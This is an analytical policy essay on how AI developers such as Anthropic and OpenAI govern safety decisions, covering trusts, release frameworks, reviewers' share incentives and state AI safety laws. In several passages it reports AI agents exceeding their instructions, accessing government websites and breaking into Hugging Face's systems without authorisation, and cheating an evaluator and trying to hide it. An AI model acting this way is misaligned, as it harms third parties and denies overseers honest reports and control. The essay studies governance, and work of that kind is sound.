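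Fried and Reiter interpret OpenAI's firing of Altman the same way. The firing nearly wiped out the investors, and several of the researchers most concerned about safety later left to start competing companies.

They think Anthropic has avoided such a crisis partly because of its override power, which they call a "kill switch". They predict that few companies will choose guardians whom investors can't remove. They also doubt that guardians at one or two companies can do much good, because rivals without guardians will take up the profitable projects those companies abandon.

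### Guardians who can lose their jobs for being expensive

Guardians aren't insulated from investors if investors can remove them for costing too much. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, written before the listing, raises the concern that the trust may be unable to do anything stockholders dislike. A trust matters most when safety is very expensive, which is also when investors would most want to overrule it. Investors may not even need a vote, because trustees who expect to lose one could back down first.

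Fried and Reiter accept much of this. They write that the override makes Anthropic's guardians more likely to do too little, and they don't claim to know whether society is better off with guardians whom investors can't remove. So the disagreement is mostly about which mistake is worse. An investor can spread money across many companies and recover from one guardian's bad decision, but the public may not recover from the release of a sufficiently dangerous model. However, if guardians destroy their company, they can no longer make it safer.

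Both cases ended in failure, but neither fits the argument very well. The Ben & Jerry's arrangement lasted two decades before it failed. Unilever's losses also had other causes, including investors' dislike of its failed £50 billion bid for GlaxoSmithKline's consumer health business in early 2022. (Fried has been an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the Ben & Jerry's disputes.) An override would probably have spared Unilever much of the trouble, but it would have done so by ensuring that the directors lost the dispute at the start. The Israeli sales would have continued either way.

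The breadth of the directors' job seems at least as much to blame. A "social mission" can cover almost anything, including a foreign conflict that Unilever is unlikely to have considered when it bought Ben & Jerry's. A guardian who can only delay the release of a dangerous AI model has far fewer ways to surprise investors.

OpenAI's case is even weaker evidence. WilmerHale's investigation found that concerns about product safety hadn't prompted Altman's dismissal, so the board may not have been sacrificing investors' interests to the mission. An override power would also have been too slow to help, because the staff reversed the decision within days. Since then OpenAI's safety committee, whose members investors can't remove, has formally delayed two models, with no sign that investors suffered much.

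Newspapers offer more cases, which Fried and Reiter don't count. The guardians at The Times and The Wall Street Journal, whom Rupert Murdoch couldn't remove on his own, each accepted an editor's departure with little resistance. They had narrower powers than Anthropic's trustees, but their record suggests that guardians with secure positions are at least as likely to do too little as too much.

We can learn little from Anthropic's record so far. Its trustees and executives have had no public fight, which could mean that the override has kept the trustees sensible, that the executives have made decisions the trustees agree with, or that the trustees haven't been paying enough attention. The empty board seat also has more than one possible explanation.

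With so few cases, I wouldn't put much weight on anyone's prediction.

But the cases suggest that the grounds for removing a guardian matter as much as the power to remove one. Oregon lets management companies restrict a doctor's shares only for listed causes. Anthropic's investors could likewise be allowed to remove a trustee for fraud or neglect, but not for making an expensive decision.

### What founder control keeps out

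The founders' extra votes are meant to protect them from outside shareholders, according to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*. That protection should be strong, since a hedge fund that bought a tenth of the company and wanted faster launches couldn't replace a single director without the founders' or the trust's agreement. The filing warns that Class A holders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of any shareholder vote.

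Investors often accept such terms. Lichtenberg cites the finance professor Jay Ritter's finding that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in America in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Since 1980, technology companies with several classes have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class have trailed by 2.4 points. These returns are evidence against the idea that investors without votes usually do badly. They don't show that giving shareholders less power improves a company, since founders with the most promising businesses can demand the most control.

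Founder control does not limit the founders' own commercial aims. At the offer price, each founder's shares were worth about $20 billion. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their stake, which would leave about $4 billion. The pledge weakens the personal motive to raise the share price, but founders can also want the shares to rise so that there is more money for good causes, as with OpenAI's nonprofit.

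The founders may also want to move quickly for reasons that have little to do with wealth. Mowshowitz reads the filing as a plan to use AI to build better AI, with a warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it doesn't. Someone who believes the world is safer with Anthropic at the frontier can sincerely treat almost any commercial goal as part of the mission.

Anthropic has also committed itself to spending roughly $900 billion over many years, Zinner reports, nearly all of it on computing power and infrastructure. About $70.7 billion falls due in the twelve months after September 2026. Its revenue in the third quarter was $17 billion. Anthropic has to pay most of this whether or not it delays a model, like the invented medical practice with its fixed fee. The founders signed these contracts, and no voting structure can reduce the amount owed under them.

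Some of the companies Anthropic owes money to are also shareholders. Seven chip and computing companies, including Google, Nvidia and Microsoft, bought $26 billion of Class N stock alongside the public offering. They got no general votes, but suppliers' contracts with Anthropic determine when it can draw on their financing and what happens if it doesn't pay its rent. Zinner notes that these rights don't prove any supplier has used them to apply pressure. The offering made Anthropic less dependent on supplier financing for now, because the roughly $117 billion it expects to keep would cover the first year's commitments with about $46 billion left over.

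Only the trust is well placed to restrain the founders from inside the company. If the founders and their employees can overrule it, it offers the least protection when the founders are the ones who need restraining.

### What investors were promised

*Anthropic goes public* (Vonk, 2026) describes a letter from the founders that accompanied the prospectus. The founders want to keep the option of moving more slowly to make their systems safer, even if that puts them at a competitive disadvantage, and they cite a model they held back because of its hacking abilities. They also promise to keep advertising out of Claude, since advertising revenue would pressure them to maximise how much people use it. The first risk listed is that Anthropic's models have behaved in unintended, misaligned or autonomous ways and may do so again.

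These warnings give Anthropic some legal protection, because an investor who loses money on a delayed model will find it harder to argue that the company hid its priorities. But the founders only reserved the right to slow down, so nobody can require them to do it.

Mowshowitz was less impressed than Vonk. He thinks the filing plays down both the danger of AI and Anthropic's willingness to pay for safety, apparently to make Anthropic sound like a normal company. He also took the filing to mean that Anthropic wouldn't slow the development of frontier models unless the rest of the industry did too.

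### The first weeks as a public company

Anthropic and its founders sold 980 million shares at $83 each. Financer's *Anthropic IPO* attributes 23.65 million of these to the seven founders, who therefore received almost $2 billion. On the second day of trading, the price fell back almost to $83 before closing at $88.91.

Eleven days after the listing, Anthropic announced the six-week delay to its next frontier model. No other developer had agreed to match it, so Mowshowitz's reading of the filing was too pessimistic, at least for a short delay. The shares rose on the news, and Fortune reported that they were about 45% above the offer price by 4 December, so the new structure has not yet had to protect a safety decision that investors opposed. Dario Amodei announced the delay as chief executive, so it is also weak evidence of how the trust would act if he wanted to press ahead.

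A harder test would come if growth disappointed and a decision made for safety slowed it further. Vonk notes that Anthropic now has to report every quarter to people who expect a return, and that nobody knows how the company will balance its duties when results are poor. Class A shareholders couldn't vote the directors out, but they could sell their shares. A lower share price would make raising money more expensive for Anthropic and would hurt employees who own shares. If the trust then tried to replace the director in its designated seat, those employees might get to vote on the change.

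## Safety officers, release rules and staff shares inside the company

Employees test a model, write up the results and recommend what to do before it reaches OpenAI's safety committee or Anthropic's directors. These employees know more about the model than most directors do, but they work for the executives who want to sell it, and many own shares in the company.

### From test results to a decision

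OpenAI's rules set two levels of dangerous ability. As OpenAI defines them, a model at the "High" level could make existing routes to severe harm worse, while one at the "Critical" level could open up new routes. Under the company's Preparedness Framework, a release then goes through four stages:

1. Staff test the model and write one report on what it can do and another on the planned safeguards.
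2. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of internal safety leaders, reviews both reports. It can recommend approval, more testing or stronger protection.
3. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the decision and accepts whatever risk remains.
4. The board's safety committee can review the decision and ask for more information, and the board can reverse it. The framework doesn't mention the committee's newer power to halt a release itself.

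The advisory group depends heavily on the people it advises. OpenAI's leadership appoints its members for one-year terms, decides whether to reappoint them, and picks the chair, who has the final say within the group. Leadership can also decide without the group, because OpenAI doesn't want it to be able to "filibuster". This is sensible up to a point, since the group could otherwise block a model without giving a reason, simply by never finishing its review. But the clause isn't limited to late reviews, so a chief executive could also use it to avoid an awkward recommendation.

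If leadership overrules the group, the framework gives the group no explicit right to appeal to the safety committee. Any employee can report a suspected breach of the framework, but overruling the group isn't a breach. Any employee can also ask for a summary of the group's advice.

The staff job behind this process has been unstable. SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that OpenAI reassigned its head of preparedness, Aleksander Madry, in mid-2024. Of the two executives who took over, one left the company and the other, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, moved to other work. *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* (2025) reports that he became an intern on a healthcare team, apparently by choice. By December 2025 the company was advertising for a new head. A newcomer probably has less influence over executives than someone who has done the job for years, though none of this shows that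 OpenAI moved anyone for saying no.

Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy gave a safety specialist a share in the decision. Staff sent similar reports to the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer, who made "the ultimate determination" together. The officer also had to make sure that safety work got enough resources. Stelling and colleagues couldn't tell whether the officer was supposed to make decisions or challenge them. Doing both is hard, because an officer who has approved a model is badly placed to investigate whether the approval was a mistake.

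Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of May 2025, staff could report breaches to the safety officer anonymously, and complaints about the officer went to the board. Anthropic also promised not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop employees from raising safety concerns publicly. Some medical management companies had used such agreements against doctors.

Anthropic's current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) centers on regular risk reports and sets rules for choosing outside reviewers and giving them access. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers the checks a model goes through before Anthropic's own staff can use it. It also includes Claude's review of the risk assessment, which may catch mistakes but is hardly independent.

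It is hard to tell who decides at Google DeepMind, because the third version of its framework mentions only an "appropriate governance function", while the second named three internal councils. The table compares the six developers using the documents that Stelling and colleagues assessed.

| Developer | Who advises | Who decides | Who can intervene |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or a delegate | The board, whose safety committee can review the decision |
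| Anthropic, before February 2026 | Staff and sometimes outsiders, with no standing committee | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The board, which received the reports |
| Google DeepMind | Unnamed | Unnamed | Unclear |
| Meta | Leaders from several disciplines | A leadership team | Unclear |
| Microsoft | Unclear | Senior executives with delegated authority | Unclear |
| xAI | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |

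There is a reasonable case for letting the chief executive decide whether to release a model, but it depends on the chief executive hearing the safety staff's real opinion, which is less likely if he or she also controls their jobs. The case is that one person can weigh the danger of a release against the harm of withholding it, act quickly, and take the blame if the decision goes wrong, while a safety officer with a veto might be too cautious.

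### Twelve developers compared

Stelling and colleagues also scored the frameworks of the twelve developers they compared, using 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They gave each company a percentage for what it had committed to in writing. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the highest-scoring company on each criterion would have scored 54%.

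The largest gap was in governance, which covers who makes decisions and who checks them. The median score was 20%, but a company that matched its best peers would have scored 75%. Measuring AI's risks may require science that nobody has done yet, whereas risk committees and audit departments have existed for a long time. Low governance scores therefore probably reflect companies' choices more than the limits of what is possible.

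| Safeguard | Highest score | Other developers |
|---|---|---|
| Senior risk officer | Anthropic, 75% | None above 25%, and eight at zero |
| Managers' committee devoted to risk | G42, 90% | Meta 25%, Amazon 10%, the rest zero |
| Board committee overseeing risk | OpenAI and Naver, 90% | Anthropic 25%, the rest 10% or less |
| Internal audit | Microsoft, 50% | Seven at zero, including OpenAI and Meta |
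| Outside audit | G42, 90% | Anthropic 75%, OpenAI 50%, the rest 25% or less |
| Promise not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings | Nobody | All at zero |

Internal auditors check whether the rest of a company follows its own procedures. Without them, a board may have to rely on executives to report their own lapses. Outside audits can help, but Anthropic limited its audits to checking whether staff had followed the procedure. An auditor could therefore confirm that the right people had signed a report without judging whether its conclusion made sense.

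OpenAI scored 90% for having an advisory committee, but only 50% for having someone who can challenge management, partly because leadership can act without the committee.

These scores measure promises, and a company may behave better or worse than it promises. A developer that isn't close to building a dangerous model can promise a lot without giving up much, which might help explain why G42, an Emirati company, scored higher on governance than OpenAI. The researchers also based their criteria on a framework that one of them, Siméon Campos, had proposed, so a developer with a different approach to risk could score badly.

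Anthropic's board has since gained a safety and risk committee, so its 25% score is out of date. OpenAI's safety committee has also gained a contractual right to approve safety decisions. But in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause if its safeguards fell short, for which it had shared the top score of 50%.

### Rules that the company can rewrite

An AI developer writes the rules that its safety staff apply, and it can rewrite them when a model is about to fail. By contrast, a clinic's owner can't rewrite the medical licensing law, and a company can't change the standards its auditor applies.

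A company can also leave its release rules unwritten. In April 2025 OpenAI's Preparedness Framework had no specific safeguards for Critical models, because the company expected to update it before any model got that far. Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI still hadn't updated the framework when it rated Astra Critical in September 2026. The safety staff had no detailed published standard for judging whether Astra's safeguards were good enough. They may have judged well, but outsiders had nothing to check their judgment against.

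By then OpenAI had a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, which it published in May 2026 to comply with Californian and European law. OpenAI (2026) said that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach. Not For Private Gain calls the new document "watered-down". It points out that the older framework requires OpenAI to stop developing a model that reaches the Critical level, at least until OpenAI has adequate safeguards, while the newer one does not. The newer one also applies mainly to models that OpenAI releases outside the company.

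The coalition also objects that OpenAI now says only that it "may" consult outside experts. This is a smaller change than it seems, because OpenAI had previously promised outside testing only when it thought a release warranted it.

California can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own published framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what counts as a violation. OpenAI has put its more demanding promises in the Preparedness Framework, which it didn't write for that law. Those promises are also easier to change. The advisory group recommends changes to the Preparedness Framework and leadership decides, whereas OpenAI has to show material changes to the newer framework to the nonprofit's safety committee and publish its reasons within 30 days.

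Most lawyers would probably have advised OpenAI to do this, because a company that can be fined for breaking its own promises has a reason to promise less.

In February 2026 a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking California's AI safety law by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without the safeguards its framework called for. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI replied that a model with high hacking ability needed those safeguards only if it could also work independently for long periods. OpenAI believed this model couldn't, based on indirect tests and the judgment of experts including the Safety Advisory Group. OpenAI had therefore written the rule, interpreted it, and appointed the advisory group it cited in support of its interpretation.

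Anthropic changed its policy more openly and more extensively. Its first policy, from 2023, committed it to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level of danger, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Eleven other companies later adopted similar frameworks. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, no longer committed the company to pausing unilaterally.

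Anthropic mainly argued that if a careful developer stops while less careful ones continue, the world may end up less safe. It therefore separated what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. Some people who had relied on the earlier promise felt misled. In a LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one critic recalled Anthropic employees saying that the policy was an explicit commitment and that people should hold the company to it.

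Another argument for the change is that strict rules can distort the findings that trigger them. Under the old policy, a finding that a model had crossed a threshold could stop the company's work. Anthropic wrote that ruling out one threshold for Claude Opus 4.6 had become difficult and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". When the evidence is ambiguous and one answer would be extremely expensive for the company, even honest staff may lean towards the other. The auditors showed a similar bias when they judged the same accounts differently depending on whom they imagined working for.

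Stelling and colleagues mention this argument and cite Anthropic's revision as an example of the move towards flexibility. The argument about incentives is good, though it doesn't show that anyone at Anthropic understated what a model could do. Removing the pause makes it easier to admit that a model is dangerous, but the admission then has less effect. The Gujarat experiment points to another solution, which is to keep the pause and have someone else measure what the model can do.

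Anthropic's published version history for the policy lists three new versions between late April and early July 2026, each with a marked-up copy that lets outsiders check the changes. By August, Anthropic had also updated its thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. Frequent changes may be sensible in such a fast-moving field.

Other developers have explained their changes less. In February 2025 xAI promised that outsiders would test its safeguards, but it had dropped the promise by August. Google DeepMind used to give doubling the 2020–2024 pace of AI progress as an example of dangerous acceleration. The next version of its policy refers only to acceleration beyond "historical rates". Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for such changes. Replacing a number with a phrase makes it much easier for an executive to dispute a reviewer's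 finding that a model has crossed the threshold.

Some rules also loosen when a competitor is less careful. OpenAI can lower its safeguards in response to a rival's release only if it concludes that this wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, announces the change publicly and stays more protective than the rival. The third version of Google DeepMind's rules also lets the company consider how much risk a release adds to what competitors have already created. Such rules are reasonable for a single company, since withholding a model does little good if everyone can get the same thing elsewhere. But if several companies follow them, the least careful one can lower the standard for all.

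### A reviewer with $4 million in shares

Suppose a safety reviewer at a listed AI company owns $4 million of its shares. She is considering whether to recommend a delay, which she expects would cut the share price by 3% and cost her $120,000. If the test results are ambiguous, she has a financial reason to interpret them generously, even though nobody has threatened her and she may never consciously think about the money.

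The reviewer's loss isn't trivial even for someone with a high salary. OpenAI offered $550,000 a year plus equity for a head of preparedness in December 2025, according to SiliconANGLE. The reviewer's loss would equal more than a fifth of that salary.

The company could pay a safety officer a fixed salary with no new shares. She would still lose money if the share price fell, until she sold the shares she already owned. Even then, she could worry about her job or her next pay rise. The company would also have to give her more cash to match her colleagues' pay, and some good researchers would rather have the shares.

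A blind trust would let a trustee sell her shares without telling her. It would make no difference on the first day, because she would know what was in it. If a year later she thought there was an even chance that the trustee had sold everything, her expected loss from the delay would be $60,000. The trust therefore works only if the trustee sells. It would also stop her from timing the sale using what she knows about unreleased models, which she could do if she sold the shares herself.

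If she has to defer selling her shares for three years, a brief fall in the price won't matter to her, but a delay that permanently loses customers to a rival will still cost her $120,000. She also has more reason to worry about accidents. Suppose she thinks an early release has a one-in-ten chance of causing a disaster that would cut the price by 40%. Her expected loss from the release is $160,000, which is more than she would lose from the delay, so she is better off financially if the company waits.

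Deferral helps only with disasters that happen within three years and hurt the company's shareholders. A model could badly harm other people without moving the share price much. Deferral also ties the reviewer's wealth to the company for longer, while a blind trust is supposed to loosen that tie.

Shares can bias a reviewer towards caution as well. Anthropic's shares rose when it announced its training delay, and a 3% rise would have made this reviewer $120,000 richer. Selling the shares removes both incentives.

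These arrangements affect the person who makes the final decision only if they also apply to the chief executive. At Anthropic's offer price, each founder's shares were worth about $20 billion, so a 3% fall would cost a founder $600 million. Counting only the fifth that the founders haven't pledged to give away, the loss would still be $120 million, a thousand times the reviewer's. The founders may care much more about other things. But if a company fixed its reviewers' pay and left the decision to a founder, it would protect the reviewers' advice from commercial pressure without protecting the decision itself.

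OpenAI's published decision-making rules specify how long members of the Safety Advisory Group serve, but they don't mention whether the members may own shares.

### When executives choose to wait

OpenAI's decision in September 2026 to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra shows that safety concerns can override plans for an imminent launch. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The Associated Press reports that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and that OpenAI had to weigh this against its unauthorised behaviour. Customers pay for persistence, so fixing the safety problem might have made the model less attractive to them.

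The decision was also part of a wider slowdown. A week earlier, OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that its agents had exceeded their instructions, including by accessing government websites without authorisation. On the day it announced its Astra decision, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run.

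OpenAI's caution that week may have been good politics as well as good safety practice. Its president was due at a White House meeting with other AI executives the next day, and several states were already pressing the company over its agents' attack on Hugging Face. Jackson points out that GPT-6 Astra stayed on the market even though the UK's AI Security Institute had just found that it carried out unsanctioned attacks in tests more often than earlier OpenAI models.

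Neither the Associated Press nor Jackson reports whether the Safety Advisory Group recommended withholding the new model or whether the nonprofit's committee required it. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* (2026), the researcher Fazl Barez welcomed the decision but wanted a way to find out how OpenAI had reached it. Andrea Baronchelli, who studies complex systems, saw little to debate, since nobody asks whether a carmaker should sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail.

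Amodei (2026) said in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that no incident had prompted Anthropic's decision in November to delay training for six weeks. Anthropic would also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into more capable AI. Separately, Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up.

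A six-week delay at Anthropic may do little to slow AI development as a whole, since no other developer had agreed to match it. But it gives the company time to improve its security and alignment, which could be worth more than the lost time.

Both decisions show that executives were willing to wait. To show that its safety judgments were insulated from them, a company would need to hold back a model its executives wanted to release. Anthropic's policy no longer required a pause, so Amodei could presumably have cancelled the delay he announced. At OpenAI, the people who decided against GPT-6.1 Astra could have approved it instead, unless the nonprofit's committee had stopped them.

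A lack of open conflict isn't necessarily a bad sign. Good safety staff may persuade executives early, and a chief executive who expects the committee to refuse may not ask. The two delays that OpenAI's committee formally requested come closest to a test of insulation, but its chair recalled no pushback, so we can't infer from them what would happen if the company resisted.

OpenAI could provide better evidence fairly easily, because its framework already requires it to document the Safety Advisory Group's decisions and reasoning. Without giving away trade secrets, it could publish how often the group advised delay and how often leadership rejected the group's advice or went ahead without it.

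## What a law protecting AI safety decisions would have to contain

OpenAI could publish how often its executives overrule their safety advisers, but no law requires it to. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union now regulate the developers of the most powerful AI models, mostly by requiring them to describe how they manage risk. None of these laws gives the people who judge a model's safety the final say. A law that protected those people would have to specify which decisions are protected and who makes them, secure the decision-makers' jobs, pay and budgets, ban contracts that override these protections, and let somebody outside the company enforce it.

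### What current law requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and requires those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework has to describe how the company reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when it decides to release a model or use it extensively in-house. It doesn't have to assign that decision to anyone in particular, so a company could apparently comply even if it left the decision to its head of sales.

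New York and Illinois copied most of this. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* lists four duties in New York's original bill, including an outside review of the safety plan and a ban on firing employees who flag risks. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) mentions no such ban in the amended act, under which companies need only explain how they use outside assessors. According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), Illinois went further than the other two states by requiring a yearly audit.

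| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, AI Safety Measures Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | 29 September 2025 | December 2025, amended 27 March 2026 | 6 July 2026 |
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, but frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Time to report a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Outside audit | Not required | Not required | Every year |
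| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Who can sue the company | The attorney general, and employees over retaliation | The attorney general | The attorney general |

The European Union's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of the riskiest general-purpose models since August 2025. Developers can show compliance by signing a voluntary code of practice. Those who sign its safety chapter must put a senior executive in charge of monitoring risk management, and that executive may not also run research or product development. This is the closest any of these rules comes to a firewall. The European Commission has been able to fine developers since August 2026, but the Act gives employees and the public no right to sue a developer that breaches these duties.

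### Which decisions to reserve

California's medical board lists the decisions that only a doctor may make. A similar list for AI companies could start with five:

1. which tests a model must take, and when they are complete
2. whether the results show a dangerous ability
3. whether the safeguards are good enough for the planned use, including use by the company's own staff
4. whether to stop a training run or a test after a warning sign
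5. what the board and the authorities hear about any of this.

The release itself is the obvious sixth, but it is much harder to take away from management.

SB 53 already requires large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of the dangers of internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. It does much less about the fourth and fifth decisions. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the law didn't cover the OpenAI hacking incident, and that Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, thinks this was a mistake. Losing control of a model is a reportable incident only if someone dies or is injured. Harm from a cyberattack by a model counts only if it results from a "catastrophic risk", which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage.

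A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring can also count, if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's agents did cheat an evaluator and try to hide it, so a lawyer could argue that this clause applied. But the company is the first to judge whether the risk was materially greater, and it has a strong incentive to decide that it wasn't. Reserving the fifth decision would give it to someone with less at stake.

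### Who should make them, and whether to license them

The law would also have to define who is qualified. Illinois requires auditors to have technical expertise in the safety of frontier models, but no state sets qualifications for a company's own reviewers. Sharma, a law professor at Fordham University, would create a licensed profession. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Harmful AI mostly comes from bad engineering decisions. Developers built hundreds of AI tools for Covid-19 within months, and a review of 62 diagnostic models found none fit for clinical use.
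2. Buyers can't judge these systems, regulators lack expertise and move slowly, and courts struggle with harms that are diffuse or hard to trace.
3. Engineers know the technology best and many want to do good, but they act on their employers' orders.
4. An engineer who could lose a licence for careless work has a strong reason to refuse such orders, and can point to a professional standard when refusing.
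5. Congress should therefore create a federal board to license engineers who build commercial AI, set technical and ethical standards, and discipline those who break them. People harmed by careless work could sue the engineer for malpractice.

The fourth premise matters most for a firewall, and the evidence for it from medicine is mixed. A licence makes a doctor's refusal more credible. But Mortazavi finds that after four decades of corporate medicine, American doctors have less control over their patients' care, even though they were licensed throughout.

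Sharma also wants to stop engineers from blaming one another. In 1981 a walkway at the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City collapsed and killed 114 people. The American Society of Civil Engineers' conduct committee held the engineer who sealed the final design responsible for the whole design, including parts others had handled. Someone who signed for an entire AI model on the same terms would want to see every test result first.

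The licence wouldn't cover some of the most dangerous work, though. Sharma exempts research that isn't meant for public consumption, much as laboratory research by doctors doesn't count as practising medicine. But OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during testing, before any release. The law would have to require a licence for training and testing frontier models, even when a company calls that work research.

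Another difficulty is that the field has no settled body of knowledge. Bryan Choi, a legal scholar who has considered whether to treat software engineers as professionals, doubts that AI engineering has enough agreed standards for malpractice law. Sharma replies that this is a reason to organise the profession, because doctors also improved their standards as they organised. Sharma's argument is fair for careless errors, such as testing a model on its own training data. It is less persuasive for judging whether a model will deceive people when the stakes are high, because nobody yet has a reliable method to teach or enforce. Psychiatrists also took six years to write the diagnostic manual that Sharma offers as a model, which is longer than ChatGPT has existed.

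Courts in malpractice cases also judge professionals largely by what their peers do. If the few companies at the frontier all release models despite the same unresolved doubts about safety, an engineer who does the same may meet the standard of care.

An AI engineer also has no individual patient. Sharma reasonably replies that accountants and structural engineers owe duties to strangers too. But releasing a model, unlike a walkway collapse, may help some strangers while endangering others, and a duty to the public doesn't specify how the engineer should weigh one group against the other.

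To reduce the risk of industry capture, Sharma suggests appointing as many outsiders as practitioners to the licensing board and giving enforcement to a separate agency. Finding knowledgeable outsiders may be difficult. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with thirteen authors, advises California on carrying out SB 53. Since working on it, one author has joined Anthropic, another has joined the state office that receives incident reports, and one of the report's advisers has joined OpenAI. These moves show how small the pool of experts is, though they don't discredit the report's advice.

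Companies might also move elsewhere, but they would gain little if the law covered every model sold in its jurisdiction, as New York's does. Dougherty (2026) cites lawmakers' estimate that California, New York and Illinois make up about 40% of the American AI market, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three laws already amount to a national standard in practice. A licence for engineers is easier to escape, because a company can train a model abroad with unlicensed staff and then sell it in America. The law would have to require a licensed engineer's signature on every model sold there, wherever the company built it.

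### Protecting the reviewers' jobs, pay and budget

SB 53's protection from retaliation is stronger than its other provisions. It covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of serious incidents. A company may not punish them for reporting that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, or that it has broken the law, to the attorney general, a federal authority or their own manager. If an employee shows that speaking up contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. A court can order temporary relief, which stays in place during an appeal.

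Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticises late amendments for narrowing who qualifies for protection. The California Legislature's analysis confirms that lawmakers removed contractors, which is a serious gap if a company hires outsiders to test its models. But the employees who are still covered are roughly the ones a firewall needs the law to protect.

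The bigger problem is that the law protects warnings of catastrophe but not ordinary professional judgment. It probably covers a reviewer who tells her manager that a model could help kill thousands of people, but it may not cover one who reports that the tests need another month to finish, even though such advice is far more common and may be just as unwelcome.

A better rule would give senior reviewers a single fixed term of perhaps five years, so that they don't have to worry about reappointment, and would allow their removal only for causes such as misconduct or incompetence. The company would have to notify an outside authority before breaking up the team or discussing a reviewer's departure, a safeguard that The Wall Street Journal's editor lacked.

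According to WSGR Data Advisor, a law firm's publication, Illinois has adopted similar protections against retaliation, but only the attorney general can enforce its act. Connecticut's rules against retaliation took effect in October 2026.

The draft rule would require reviewers to sell their shares and earn a fixed salary. No state requires this. The European code encourages companies to set incentives against excessive risk-taking but leaves the details to them. Illinois is stricter about outside auditors. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* explains that the auditor and the developer may hold no financial interest in each other. Goodfire therefore could not audit Anthropic, which owns a stake in it, though it apparently could audit OpenAI. The rule still lets the developer hire and pay the auditor.

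Safety budgets have even less protection. New York will charge large developers for the cost of its new oversight office, and Illinois may do the same, so regulators have a source of money that a company's own safety team lacks. The European code asks companies to provide adequate resources without fixing an amount. In California, state senator Josh Becker introduced a much stricter bill, SB 27, on 7 December 2026. Mowshowitz (2026) explains in *RTFB* that it would set minimum spending on safety and security, limit the share of computing power that companies use for AI research, and delay the use of new models in that research.

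A company could meet a spending minimum without giving its safety reviewers any more money. Suppose it must spend $500 million on safety and security, and already spends $450 million on guarding its data centres and filtering customers' requests. It could spend the remaining $50 million on the same work. The rule would work better if it reserved money and computing power for the reviewers' own tests and let the reviewers decide how to use both.

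### Contracts and outside enforcement

Oregon bans contracts that hand control of a medical practice back to its management company. An AI law could similarly void any agreement that makes money, votes or jobs depend on how a reviewer decides. That would cover a loan that becomes repayable if a launch is delayed, or a bonus for the head of safety when a model ships on time. SB 53 voids only agreements that silence employees. It also doesn't apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with the federal government, so a federal agency could in principle override it by contract.

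A ban of this kind cannot remove fixed costs such as Anthropic's commitments to pay for computing power, because voiding those contracts would leave the company without the computers it needs, including for safety tests.

The state laws are weakest on enforcement. In California, only the attorney general can seek penalties for breaking the framework or reporting rules, and legislators cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Anthropic took in that much about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* notes that New York's law does not allow private lawsuits. California exempts incident reports from public records requests, but from January 2027 it will publish anonymised summaries of them and of employees' complaints.

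Attorneys general, unlike most members of the public, can sue when a charity departs from its purpose. California and Delaware used their powers over charities to bargain with OpenAI. But these powers work only where a charity controls the developer, so they give states no comparable leverage over Anthropic, Google or Meta. Their use also depends on elected officials, who may have other priorities.

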